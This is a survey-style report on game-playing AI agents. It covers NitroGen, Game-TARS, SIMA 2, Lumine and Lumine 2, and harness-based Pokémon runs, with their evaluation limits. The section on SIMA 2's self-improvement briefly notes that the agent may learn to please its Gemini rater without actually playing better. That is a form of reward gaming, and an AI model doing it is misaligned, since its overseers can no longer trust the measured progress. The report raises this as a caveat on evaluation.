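The team tested the model on 30 tasks in ten commercial games, five of them 2D and five 3D. Eleven tasks involve combat, ten involve navigation, and nine depend on mechanics specific to one game. Most attempts last no more than a few minutes, and the software freezes the game while the model computes. Without fine-tuning on individual games, the model achieved what the team calls "non-trivial" success rates in side-scrolling, top-down and 3D games. It did about as well on randomly generated levels as on fixed ones, so memorised layouts can't explain all its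 success. But each game's rate is based on only 15 attempts, five for each of three tasks, and the team did not hold these games out of training. The results are therefore evidence that one network can play many recorded games and cope with new levels in some of them.

The paper's best-known result, an improvement of "up to 52%" on unseen games, comes from a separate experiment, the only one that tests transfer to a new game. For each of two games, the team left the game out of the initial training, fine-tuned the model on recordings of it, and compared the model with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings. In a 3D action role-playing game, with 30 hours of recordings, the initial training raised success in combat tasks by 52%, in navigation by 25% and in tasks specific to the game by 5%. These gains are relative, so if the network trained from scratch had succeeded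 in 20% of combat tasks, a 52% improvement would raise that to 30.4%.

Averaged over different amounts of data, the gain was 25% for that game and 10% for a roguelike (a dungeon game with random levels) seen from above at an angle, a style less common in the training data. This pattern makes sense because fighting and walking work similarly in many games, so experience of them carries over, but any player new to a game has to learn its unusual mechanics afresh. Both networks trained on recordings of the game itself, so the 52% is not evidence of zero-shot play.

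### Game-TARS and its tests on new games

The evaluation of ByteDance's Game-TARS comes closer to a zero-shot test. Like SIMA 2 and Lumine 2, the model can reason in words as well as act. It is built on a vision-language model. It controls games with three operations: moving the mouse a given distance, clicking a mouse button, and pressing one or more keys. Nearly any PC game accepts these, so recordings of very different games can share one format.

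The first stage of training used about 20,000 hours of play from roughly 100 games, and the second used about 2,000 hours from roughly 500. ByteDance often gives the total as over 500 billion tokens, but about 200 billion of those came from general material such as image captions and questions about pictures. Many players spoke their thoughts aloud as they played. Software transcribed and tidied this commentary, and the model learned to produce short thoughts at moments of decision and otherwise act without them. In an ablation, thinking at every step raised the score in the number puzzle 2048 from 445 to 986 compared with no thinking, but cut the reward in Doom from 13.2 to 7.2. Thinking only at decisions was a compromise, scoring 924 in 2048 and 11.5 in Doom.

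Two of the training methods are directly relevant to playing new games. The researchers randomly reassigned keys, so "forward" might be X in one example and W in the next, and gave the current assignments in the prompt. The model therefore had to read the controls instead of pressing W out of habit. The researchers also multiplied the recorded mouse movements by random factors, because the same movement turns the camera by different amounts in different games. The model had to work out the sensitivity from the effects of its earlier movements, much as a person does in the first seconds of a new shooter.

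The strongest results come from Minecraft, which was well represented in training, although the tasks and starting positions were new. The smaller of the two main versions completed 72.0% of tasks that involve exploring and handling objects (compared with 42.1% for the best earlier agents), 55.4% of tasks in menus (36.7%) and 66.1% of fights (31.9%).

ByteDance tested Game-TARS on four games from the website Poki that were not in its training data: a race, a jumping game, the endless-running game Temple Run and a flying game. It compared the agent with OpenAI's GPT-5 and with at least four people who had never played the games. Game-TARS beat the people at the jumping and flying games, and the researchers describe its performance as near-human or better in most of the four. Few studies have directly compared an agent with human beginners on unfamiliar games, and this result is encouraging.

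It is also narrow. The researchers ran each model at least five times per game and reported its best run. An agent that succeeds in 30% of its attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, so a best-of-five score can look much better than typical play. The people's scores were also their best, which makes the comparison fairer, but neither score shows how the players usually did. The jumping and running tests lasted only 20 seconds, too short to show whether a player improves over an evening, which is half of Alexander's definition. The race ended at the first checkpoint. The software also paused the games while the models computed, so the models were not playing in real time.

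Game-TARS also outscored GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on almost all of the four maps tested in ViZDoom, a research version of Doom. Those three models are now at least a year old. ByteDance counts ViZDoom as unseen, but the training data included other shooters, so the agent had probably already learned to aim and dodge. It also did well on nearly every map in MiniWorld, a bare 3D simulator where the agent has to find objects and avoid obstacles, also without training there. So simple movement and aiming transfer well, but a strategy game or an unfamiliar management game would have been a better test of whether other skills do.

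### Larger and better-labelled collections

Newer datasets try to record what players were trying to do as well as what they pressed. For *GameHorizon Suite*, a project led from Tencent, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 experienced players to record 5,000 hours of play across 21 games, mostly big-budget ("AAA") titles such as Cyberpunk 2077 and Elden Ring. A vision-language model then described the play in about 6.2 million instructions, covering operations of 1 to 5 seconds, goals of 1 to 2 minutes and strategies of 5 to 8 minutes. An agent trained on these instructions could in principle learn that a player is opening a gate to reach a boss, a connection that is only implicit in frames and key presses.

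Wang and colleagues also used the recordings to test existing agents. Each agent saw some frames and produced a sequence of actions, which software matched to one of four options. Guessing would score 25%. NitroGen scored 22.0%, and Open-P2P, Yue and colleagues' model, scored 24.4%. JARVIS-VLA, an agent for Minecraft, scored 54.2% on recordings of Minecraft but 28.1% on the big-budget games.

The test behind those low scores put these agents at a disadvantage. Software had to translate NitroGen's gamepad actions into keys, and it marked any output that matched none of the options as wrong. A sensible action can also differ from what the recorded human did. The general-purpose models that scored far higher, led by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 69.4%, picked an answer from a list. Much of their task was recognising an action already visible in the frames. When four such models were given a short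 instruction and had to choose the next action, their average fell from 58.6% to 34.8%. The safest conclusion is that neither NitroGen nor Open-P2P can reliably predict what an expert does in an unfamiliar big-budget game.

The same project tested twelve general-purpose models on 20 long, multi-step tasks in live Minecraft play. GPT-6 Astra finished nine of them without a failed step. Ten of the twelve models finished at most two.

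General Intuition, a company that grew out of the clip-sharing service Medal in 2025, claims access to far more material than any of these projects. At its launch, it said that Medal's roughly 10 million monthly users upload about 2 billion clips a year from tens of thousands of games. These figures describe the company's supply of data and don't measure how well an agent plays. Clips are attractive for behaviour cloning because people like to save disasters and narrow escapes, which ordinary recordings of competent play lack. But a short clip contains little of the planning that fills a long game.

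### More hours or more games?

Yue and colleagues measured what additional hours do for prediction. They trained models on between 6% and 100% of about 7,000 hours of play and fitted a curve to the error on test recordings:

L(D) = L∞ + (D_c / D)^α

D is the number of frames, L∞ is the error that no amount of data would remove, and D_c and α are constants. The error is the model's perplexity on key presses, where 1 is perfect. For the largest model, L∞ was 1.111, D_c was 17 and α was 0.2336. Each doubling of the data cuts the error above L∞ by about 15%, since 2^(−0.2336) is about 0.85, and halving that error takes about 19 times as much data. At the full 500 million frames, the formula puts the error above L∞ at only about 0.02.

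This need not be discouraging, because the loss is an average over mostly repeated key presses and can barely change while the agent gets much better at the few decisions that matter. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024) reports similar curves and treats the loss as an intermediate quantity for the same reason. Direct evidence about play is more limited. Yue and colleagues judged their models' play themselves in Doom, Quake and two Roblox games, without knowing which model they were watching, and rated the largest model above the smaller ones. But they saw the best of three attempts. They also compared the models with each other and not with human players, which gives only weak support to their claim that the model is "competitive with human play".

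Game-TARS provides better evidence that variety helps. When trained on Minecraft data alone, the model had a success rate of 42% in Minecraft. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised it to 65%, and adding general images, text and recordings of other computer work raised it to 72%. But each step increased both the variety and the amount of data, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

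The main collections differ enormously in how they divide their hours:

| Collection | Hours | Games | Average hours per game | Source of the actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | 70,000 | 1 | 70,000 | Inferred from video |
| NitroGen | 40,000 | over 1,000 | about 40 | Read from gamepad overlays |
| Game-TARS | about 22,000 | about 500 | about 44 | Recorded from people |
| GameHorizon | 5,000 | 21 | 238 | Recorded from people |
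| Game2Player | 307 | 518 | 0.6 | Played by programs and AI models |

Hours of play aren't all equally useful for training either. A model learns less from an hour of an expert repeating a familiar route than from an hour of varied problems. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), which describes a policy trained on only 150 hours of synthetic play in Minecraft and Roblox, also warns that hours, frames and tokens measure different things and that ratios between them don't measure data efficiency.

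The smallest collection in the table shows how much the choice of data can matter. In *Game2Player*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write a program to play each web game. The program reads facts such as the positions of visible objects and doesn't call a model, so it can produce demonstrations with little compute. These programs supplied 87.7% of the training examples, and a vision-language model that played from screenshots supplied the rest. Training gave more weight to the last few actions before each step of progress, such as the jump that clears a gap, and less to actions that led nowhere. The trained agent sees the game only through screenshots. On 50 held-out web games, its average progress through the tasks rose from 14.3% to 31.2%. This gain is zero-shot, which makes it more relevant to the Manifold question than NitroGen's 52%. But the agent still completes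 less than a third of a task on average, even with the game paused at every step and a guide to the controls in its prompt.

Only one small experiment comes close to directly comparing the benefit of more hours of recordings with that of more games, and it tested world models, not policies that play. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), a model trained on two recordings from each of 20 games predicted 34.0% of frames exactly in five held-out games, compared with 29.2% for a model trained on a similar amount of data from only four games. The researchers ran each setting once, so the gap could be partly luck. Both models had also trained on 1,000 moments of human play in the held-out games before the test. Without that training, no model in the study predicted more than 3% of frames exactly, however many games it had seen.

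## Agents that reason and act in real time in long games

In tests of agents trained on recorded play, researchers have often paused the game while the model computed, and a typical test lasted only minutes. An ordinary player gets no such pauses and may need thirty hours to finish a story. Since 2025, a few teams have built agents that learn the controls by behaviour cloning and then play in real time while reasoning in words, as a vision-language model does. These agents have to choose each action within a fraction of a second and remember their goals for hours. Each requirement makes the other harder to meet, because a network that takes more of the past into account needs longer for each decision.

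### Five decisions a second

Lumine 2, the agent that finished Cyberpunk 2077, sends the game 30 keyboard and mouse inputs a second, but its network doesn't have to run 30 times a second. It sends the inputs in batches, one every 200 milliseconds, according to HeadTopics' *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も*, a summary of Kaneko's (2026) report of the same title for the Japanese games site AUTOMATON. Each batch therefore contains

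30 inputs per second × 0.2 seconds = 6 inputs

and the network makes five decisions a second. The run through Cyberpunk 2077 lasted 23.7 hours, which comes to

23.7 hours × 3,600 seconds × 5 decisions ≈ 427,000 decisions

and about 2.6 million inputs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked at a very different pace when it finished the puzzle game Portal. Notebookcheck reports that the game froze whenever the model needed to think, and that the whole run took about 3,300 tool calls and 24 hours of recording. That is an average of 26 seconds per call, enough time for Lumine 2 to make 130 decisions.

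Researchers call such a batch of inputs an *action chunk*. Chunks give the network six times as long to compute, but the agent carries out each one without checking the screen. If an enemy appears just after the agent captures a frame, the agent can't see it until the next frame, 200 milliseconds later. If the network then needs 150 milliseconds to compute, the agent starts to react 350 milliseconds after the enemy appeared. That delay hardly matters when the agent is walking through a city, but it can make the agent lose a sword fight. Longer chunks would give the network more time to compute but make the agent even slower to react.

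A model that misses the time budget can still make good decisions, but it makes too few of them. *OmniGameArena* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, includes a test that counts each model's thinking time against the match clock. Under this rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed about 8 actions per episode in the game SoloCraft, compared with 43 without it, and 14 instead of 84 in SharedFloor. Its score per action barely changed, and in SharedFloor that score was the highest of all the models with or without the rule. In these games a slow player gets less done, but slowness would probably hurt more in a fight, where a well-chosen dodge is useless once the blow has landed.

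### When to think

Reasoning in words is particularly slow because a language model writes its thoughts one token at a time. If a short thought takes a second, the agent misses five decisions and thirty inputs. ByteDance's *Lumine* (2025), the paper on Lumine 2's predecessor, describes two common designs and their drawbacks. Some robot systems use a slow model to reason and a separate fast one to act, but the two are hard to train together. Other agents write out their reasoning before every action, which wastes time and makes mistakes more likely when the agent must act many times a second.

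Lumine uses one network that chooses at each step whether to write a thought before acting or to act immediately. It might write a thought when a quest gives it a new destination, then run there without writing another. Game-TARS, also from ByteDance, follows a similar rule. Lumine's developers also made the whole system 25.3 times faster. A speed-up of that size would cut a five-second response to about 200 milliseconds.

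Thinking and acting can also run side by side without training the model for either. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), a background process sets a course of action, such as turning right until the gun points at the rightmost enemy, and a faster routine translates it into actions frame by frame. The researchers tried this in two scenarios from ViZDoom, the research version of Doom. They also let the model design its own division of labour, which worked well for collecting health packs but less well in a corridor full of enemies.

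*AutoPILOT* (2026) uses a harness in which the model writes small programs during play, and these keep pressing keys after the model's call has ended. With this harness, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 82.9% of the GameWorld benchmark's 170 browser-game tasks when the game was paused and 80.0% in real time. With a rival harness called VISTA, the same model's success rate fell from 84.1% to 42.9%. At least in short browser games, then, much of the performance lost to slow thinking depends on how the software turns a model's decisions into actions. The SIMA and Lumine agents use a more laborious method, which is to train a network fast enough to control the game directly.

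### From SIMA to SIMA 2

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), which follows instructions in many 3D games rather than aiming for high scores. It learned over 600 skills, such as "turn left", "climb the ladder" and "open the map". SIMA looked at the screen and used a keyboard and mouse, so it needed no access to the game's code. But its tasks were very short. *Lumine* puts the longest at about ten seconds of human play, compared with 45 minutes for OpenAI Five. SIMA couldn't write or reason in words, and it understood only the vocabulary in its annotated recordings.

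SIMA 2, from late 2025, addresses these limits by starting from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast Google model. It receives screen images and writes text that software converts into key presses, clicks and mouse movements. When a user tells it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it identifies the red one. It also follows instructions in French or Mandarin, although all its gameplay data was in English.

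Google DeepMind trained the agent in seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Satisfactory, and three research environments. Most of the training data came from people. For some recordings, one person watched the game and gave instructions while another carried them out. This meant the instructions caused the actions, whereas a player who annotates a recording afterwards may describe something they never intended.

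Recordings of people playing don't include their reasoning, so DeepMind had the larger Gemini Pro add thoughts and dialogue to a small set of good examples. DeepMind then trained the agent by reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic check for success. Throughout the initial fine-tuning, the developers mixed in ordinary Gemini training data to preserve the model's ability to talk and reason. This mostly worked, though SIMA 2's final scores were 8.4% lower than the base model's in coding, 15.4% lower in competition mathematics and 19.5% lower in science. DeepMind calls these losses modest, which slightly understates the drop in science, but other teams have seen training on actions alone destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation.

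### How close SIMA 2 comes to people

In the games it trained on, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate and came close to that of experienced players. The tasks were new and began from saved positions that were not in the training data, but the menus, maps and objects were familiar.

Human players did better when DeepMind removed the time limits, so the gap between SIMA 2 and a person playing normally is larger than the timed scores suggest. Some tasks had allowed only three seconds, and players often ran out of time because they weren't yet paying attention or the connection lagged. SIMA 2 was weakest at combat and resource gathering. Hunting a deer in Valheim, for instance, requires creeping up from downwind, striking quickly, and making split-second decisions if the deer runs.

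Ordinary Gemini models did very badly on the same kind of task, despite considerable work on their prompts. Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and Pro in 7.0%. DeepMind concluded that general training on text and images does not produce competent control, which has to be trained explicitly. That conclusion was fair for the Gemini models of 2025, but the AutoPILOT results suggest that a stronger model can now make up for the lack of such training in browser games by writing its own control programs. This would be much harder in Valheim.

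DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in two environments held out of training: ASKA, a Viking survival game released in June 2024, and MineDojo, a collection of Minecraft tasks. SIMA 2 beat SIMA by over 10% in both. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of the 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA. The Minecraft results also show the value of the Gemini base model, which had learned about zombies and cobblestone from the internet without controlling a character.

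DeepMind tested how hard these tasks are for beginners by recruiting people who had played other video games but not Minecraft or ASKA. They received written instructions about the controls and main rules. On their first attempts, they succeeded in about 19% of tasks in a sample of 16 from Minecraft and 32% in a sample of 25 from ASKA. DeepMind says SIMA 2's initial performance is "approaching" that of such beginners.

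This is one of the most relevant findings for Scott Alexander's definition, which requires play at the level of an amateur who has not practised. But DeepMind could use only first attempts, because after two or three tasks people knew the game too well to count as beginners. The definition also requires improvement at a rate comparable to a human's, and how quickly people learned in this experiment is evidence that this standard is high. People tended to fail by running out of time, while the agent tended to fail by exploring badly.

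The tasks also came with instructions, whereas a person who starts an unfamiliar game usually has to work out what to do. DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in The Gunk, a held-out story-driven adventure in which the player clears up slime with a suction tool. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, but a person told it what to do along the way. It still worked out a lot for itself. For example, it read the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen and inferred that it had to hold down the left mouse button.

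SIMA 2 could also find its way to landmarks in photorealistic worlds made by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates explorable scenes from a text description or an image. Genie creates these worlds on demand, so nobody could have recorded human play in them beforehand. That makes them a good test of whether the agent can see and move in unfamiliar surroundings. DeepMind gave examples but no success rates, and finding a landmark involves few of the rules that make a new game difficult.

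Julian Togelius, a longtime critic of narrow game-playing systems, called SIMA 2 an interesting result. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he describes playing in real time from visual input alone as "hard mode" and says that earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded.

### Practice without human demonstrations

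SIMA 2 can also improve in a game without human recordings of it. One Gemini model looks at the current situation and proposes a task that the agent can probably manage. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The developers train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeat the process.

DeepMind first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and going to sleep in a shelter. SIMA 2's scores rose over successive rounds until they passed 50 across the whole list, and on some tasks they exceeded the scores of human recordings. The method's main attraction is that it doesn't need a points counter, which most commercial games lack. Its weakness is that Gemini's ratings both train the agent and measure its progress, so part of the gain may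 come from learning to produce behavior that Gemini rates highly, whether or not the agent plays better. DeepMind reduced this risk by adjusting the rating instructions so that Gemini's ratings agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

The Manifold question bans practice, so this kind of learning could count only if it happened during the test. The ASKA experiment shows that the agent can teach itself, which is a necessary first step, but improving over rounds of retraining falls far short of improving over an evening, as a person can.

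Google DeepMind lists several other limits of SIMA 2. The agent struggles with long tasks that require it to reason through many steps and check whether it has reached its goal. It still has trouble with precise control and with reliably understanding 3D scenes. Its memory is short because a longer history would slow its responses.

DeepMind's partial remedy is a second, slower model. Gemini Pro periodically reviews the recent video, gives SIMA 2 its next instruction, and writes a summary to read at its own next turn, so that information is kept after the frames are gone. In one demonstration, the two models built a campfire by following a multi-step diagram. The design is plausible for longer games, but building a campfire is only a small test of it.

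### Lumine and a five-hour story

ByteDance presented Lumine on 13 November 2025, the same day DeepMind announced SIMA 2. Lumine attempted a much longer task, following a game's story for hours. ByteDance trained it in Genshin Impact, an open-world game in which the player explores, fights, solves puzzles and talks to characters.

Lumine builds on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters. It processes five frames a second and produces 30 inputs a second, the same rates as Lumine 2. Unlike many web agents, it doesn't jump the mouse pointer straight to a target, because in a 3D game the mouse usually turns the camera and the path of the movement matters. It must also distinguish between tapping a key and holding it down, which can have quite different effects.

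ByteDance trained the model in three stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate 1,731 hours of human play. It learned to pick up and use objects, then to fight and operate menus, and later to find its way and handle the game's special mechanics. In the second stage, another 200 hours of play with written instructions taught it to follow instructions. It then succeeded in over 80% of short tasks, which lasted from ten seconds to several minutes. In the third, 15 hours of play with written reasoning taught it when to stop and reason.

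The amounts differ so much because learning the controls takes long practice, whereas Qwen2-VL could already put a plan into words and only had to learn to connect its plans with its play.

Lumine's short-term memory holds up to 20 recent steps, which is four seconds at five steps a second. Its thoughts stay in memory longer and serve as notes. If the agent writes that it has to meet someone at the city gate, it can still read this after the frames showing the conversation are gone. But if it walks past a locked chest and doesn't mention it, nothing in its memory will remind it of the chest when it finds the key.

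With these notes, Lumine completed the main story of Mondstadt, the game's first region, which takes a person about five hours. *Lumine* describes the agent as matching an expert player's efficiency in the first act, which is about an hour long. The reasoning examples came only from that act, but Lumine performed about as well in the two later acts, so the habit of thinking at useful moments carried over. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the agent had already learned to copy recordings of people playing those later acts.

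Lumine then travelled to Liyue, a region absent from its training, and completed the first mission there, about an hour's work. It also played two other games without further training, finishing a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves and the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which lasts about five hours.

This is an impressive amount of transfer for an agent trained on only one game, but the choice of games made it easier. Wuthering Waves closely resembles Genshin Impact, with similar exploration and fast fights. Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same developer as Genshin Impact, miHoYo, and has similar menus, dialogue and quest markers. Its fights are quite different, but they are turn-based, so the agent can take its time. The agent's base model may also have read about all three games. The result is evidence that an agent can transfer its skills within a family of games, but not that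 it can transfer them to a racing or strategy game, which would make very different demands.

### Lumine 2 and its two memories

Zou trained Lumine 2 on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. That averages about 75 hours per game, far less than the 1,731 hours Lumine trained on in Genshin Impact alone. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, adds that the model is based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and that the team, led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, trained it on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. The finished agent and the game run together on a single RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card for home computers.

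Lumine 2 keeps up to 24 seconds of recent frames, six times as much as Lumine. It can use these to follow a moving enemy or to remember what is behind the character after it turns round. A second memory covers several minutes and, according to HeadTopics, stores up to 15 entries from moments when the agent stopped to think, including its thoughts and actions.

The agent can't simply remember everything, as a rough calculation shows. NitroGen's image network turns one small frame into 256 tokens, the units that such models process. At that rate and five frames a second, a 23.7-hour game would produce about 109 million tokens, while 24 seconds would produce about 31,000. Even a model that could accept the full history would take far too long to consult it five times a second. Lumine 2's developers therefore wrote software that keeps both memories up to date in sessions of any length without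 falling behind the game.

With this equipment, the agent finished the main stories of Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 hours and Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23. Lumine 2's developers believe it is the first agent to complete the whole main story of any modern big-budget game. Faisal compares the Cyberpunk run with HowLongToBeat's average of 27.3 hours for human players. The agent's shorter time means it didn't get through the story just by wandering until something happened, though it doesn't mean the agent plays better than people do, since many of them stop to look around or take on side missions.

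Lumine 2 also completed the Mondstadt story of Genshin Impact in 14.3 hours, starting from a new account. Lumine was faster, finishing the same five-hour story at a human pace, but the starting conditions may explain much of the difference. On a new account, the characters are weak and some quests open only after the player has gained experience elsewhere, so the agent has a lot to do besides the story.

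### How a few minutes of memory can last a whole game

The length of these runs is surprising when one considers how many chances they offer to fail. Suppose every decision carried the same small risk of a mistake that ends the run. To have an even chance of getting through 427,000 decisions, the agent would need a risk *p* that satisfies

(1 − p)^427,000 = 0.5

which gives p ≈ 0.0000016, or about one fatal mistake in 616,000 decisions. No present agent is likely to be that reliable. It doesn't have to be, because most mistakes in a story game are not fatal. A character who dies returns at the last checkpoint, and one who takes a wrong turn can walk back. What matters is whether the agent eventually gets out of trouble.

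The game also records much of what an agent would otherwise have to remember. Cyberpunk 2077 lists current missions, marks the next destination on the map and saves the player's equipment. An agent that has forgotten the last hour can look at the screen and carry on. This is probably a large part of why an agent with a few minutes of memory can finish a game that lasts a day. People rely on the same help when they return to a game after a week. A detective game in which the player must connect two remarks made three hours apart would be much harder for Lumine 2, as would a survival game that doesn't mark where the player buried their tools.

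The developers' analysis of the failures fits this explanation. They conclude that low-level control is no longer the main bottleneck, and that the recurring failures come from memory and in-context learning. The agent can usually carry out the actions it chooses, but it loses track of things it has seen or doesn't adapt to new information from the game. Aiming, driving and menus, which Gemini models failed at in 2025, look increasingly manageable. But learning during play, which the improvement clause in Alexander's definition requires, is still a weakness.

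The agent's control is still weak in places. The developers measured close combat, shooting, menu use, navigation and driving separately, in games that included Black Myth: Wukong, Counter-Strike 2 and Forza Horizon 5. Longer initial training improved all five skills. Further training improved most tasks but lowered the shooting score, perhaps because the skills compete within one set of weights, which was also a problem in the shared Atari networks. According to Kaneko's headline, performance also varies from game to game and the agent can be rather clumsy.

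### Familiar games, new chapters and unseen games

SIMA 2, Lumine and Lumine 2 have all been tested on tasks that resemble their training data to different degrees. Gamer, miHoYo's agent from November 2026, is a useful comparison because it plays Honkai: Star Rail, which Lumine and Lumine 2 played without training on it.

| Agent | Games in its training data | New content in those games | Games outside its training data |
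|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | Close to experienced players on short tasks | Not tested separately | Some success in 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task; the start of The Gunk, with a person giving instructions |
| Lumine | Five-hour Mondstadt story | First mission in Liyue, about an hour | 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves; first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, about five hours |
| Gamer | About 1,000 hours of annotated Honkai: Star Rail play | About 80% and 84% of the milestones in two side quests | No result known |
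| Lumine 2 | Full main stories of Cyberpunk 2077 and Marvel's Spider-Man 2 | Main story of Phantom Liberty | Hours of progress in Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero |

The most impressive results are in the second column, and they depend on agents copying people who played the same game. Results further right are shorter or vaguer. Even Phantom Liberty, the longest story in the third column, is an expansion of a game that Lumine 2 had already learned.

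In Honkai: Star Rail, Lumine had reached a definite milestone a year earlier without training on the game. The claim for Lumine 2 is only that it made hours of "meaningful progress". Hours played are a weak measure of progress, because an agent can run around and win small fights for a long time without getting much further. Phantom Blade Zero is a more informative choice in one respect, because it is a new action game and the base model was probably trained on few guides to it.

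Gamer's results in Honkai: Star Rail don't show whether training on the game makes an agent better at it, because its two side quests differ from the chapter that Lumine played. TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse* (2026) reports that a team including miHoYo's Honkai AI researchers released GameScaling, a family of game-playing models, in October 2026. A game company has an advantage in this work because it can record as much licensed play as it likes.

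Zou lists more than 30 other games in which Lumine 2 made substantial progress, some in the training data and some not. They include World of Warcraft, The Witcher 3, Diablo IV and Death Stranding 2. Together with the shooting and driving tests, these games cover a broad range, but they lean heavily towards games in which the player controls one character. Neither Zou nor HeadTopics names a strategy game or a flight simulator, and the Manifold question mentions both.

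All the Lumine 2 figures are recent and come from its developers. The paper appeared on 1 December 2026, and the team released the model's weights, training data and software two days later. Other researchers can therefore test it on games the developers didn't choose and count how many runs get stuck, which the completion time of a successful run doesn't show. Doing well in such a test would be much stronger evidence of generality than finishing another story from the training set.

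### From hours to months

DeepMind has chosen EVE Online, a game in which an agent can't rely on quest markers and a few minutes of memory. In August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton described a partnership with the game's studio, Fenris Creations. Thousands of players have shared the game's single universe since 2003. They trade, form alliances and go to war, with lasting effects on everyone else.

A pilot in EVE may need to remember who broke an agreement last year, or spend several months building a business before it makes a profit. Moufarek and Bolton list memory that today's models can't manage among the project's main research problems, along with planning over weeks to years, learning new skills without losing old ones, and dealing with many other players. The long story runs involve almost no dealing with other players. Human rivals in EVE would notice an agent's habits and change their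 plans in response, which characters in Cyberpunk 2077 don't do.

DeepMind has announced a research programme but has not yet reported any playing results. Its agents will start in an offline copy of EVE Online. They will then move to EVE Frontier, a related game in which players can program parts of the world and so change the rules an agent has learned. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into the live game only once their abilities are mature.

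## General-purpose language models that play through a harness

SIMA 2 and Lumine 2 could control their games only after training on a large amount of recorded play. A general-purpose model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini can start without that training if it has a harness. Since early 2025 the best-known demonstration has been Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy. The player walks through towns and caves seen from above, catches creatures and trains them to fight. To finish, the player must win eight badges, get through a cave called Victory Road and beat a series of champions called the Elite Four. Fights are turn-based and standing still does no harm, so the game suits a model that takes ten seconds to choose each step. Several models have now finished Red or a closely related game. How strong this evidence is depends on how much the harness helped them and how much their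 training data covered the game.

### One turn of the loop

For *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5*, Hu wrote a very simple harness of about 800 lines of code that let Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 play a Chinese fan translation of Pokémon FireRed, the 2004 remake of Red.

At the start of each turn, the harness waits until the picture stops changing, takes a screenshot and doubles its size. It sends the model this picture, the model's own notes, up to 20 turns of recent history and a fixed question about what to do next. The model writes brief reasoning, for instance that a dialogue box is open and the door is at the bottom of the room. It then makes a *tool call*, a structured request that the harness can carry out. Here the call lists buttons to press, such as A, A, down, down. The harness presses them in the emulator (a program that imitates the console),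 and then the next turn begins.

Fable 5 averaged 3.3 presses per call. Over 2,000 turns, each turn took about 12 seconds and cost just under four cents.

The model has two kinds of memory, summaries and notes. Every 20 turns, the harness has the model write a summary, then deletes the full history, including the pictures. The notes last until the model overwrites them. On an early route, Fable 5 bumped into a ledge, found the gap in it, and wrote a note that the character can cross ledges only downwards. It had no trouble with ledges for the rest of the run. Wrong notes can persist too. In an earlier run, a small model wrote that movement failed in every direction, then followed this note instead of what the screen showed for more than 1,800 turns, until Hu abandoned the run.

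The game probably stood still for most of the session, although Hu describes it as running in real time. The session lasted 6 hours and 45 minutes, but the in-game clock advanced by only about 19 minutes, and according to the prompt, the game moves on only when the model acts.

### What a harness can take over

Hu's harness supplies only a picture, a way to press buttons and somewhere to write. Many harnesses supply more, and each addition removes some of the work of playing:

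| The harness supplies | The model no longer has to |
|---|---|
| Coordinates read from the game's memory | Work out from the picture where the character is |
| A map of walkable squares | Tell floor from wall, or remember the shape of a place it has left |
| Pathfinding | Plan a route and correct it along the way |
| Lasting notes and summaries | Fit the whole game into the text it can take in at once |
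| A second model as critic | Notice by itself that it is going in circles |
| A paused clock | Decide before the situation changes |

A pathfinding tool does more of the model's work than it may seem to. Suppose the exit is on the far side of a cave. A model with only screenshots has to recognise the walls, guess which passage leads to the exit, remember the dead ends and notice when a step has failed. With the tool, the model names the exit and an ordinary search program finds the way. The program can do this because it has the positions of the walls, which the model would otherwise have to work out from the screenshots.

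Notes are easier to justify, because people bring their own memory to any game. The model also still has to decide what is worth writing down. Hu recounts an example from Anthropic in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, after 14,000 steps, was stuck in the second town with 31 files of notes, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Claude Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into folders.

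Developers add these aids because models have been bad at seeing. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic streamed playing Pokémon Red in 2025, needed an overlay to make sense of the pixel art. It had to work out its position again after every move. Hu examined nine of the better-known open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that only one gave the model screenshots alone. That one had no memory and stopped after 100 turns. Another never passed the screenshot to the model, which worked entirely from data and text that the software had extracted.

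### Claude, Gemini and GPT in Pokémon

The main runs differ in so many ways that nobody can rank the models from them:

| Model | Game | Result | Reported length | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Red | Got near the third gym | About 35,000 actions | Game data as text, overlay, navigation tool |
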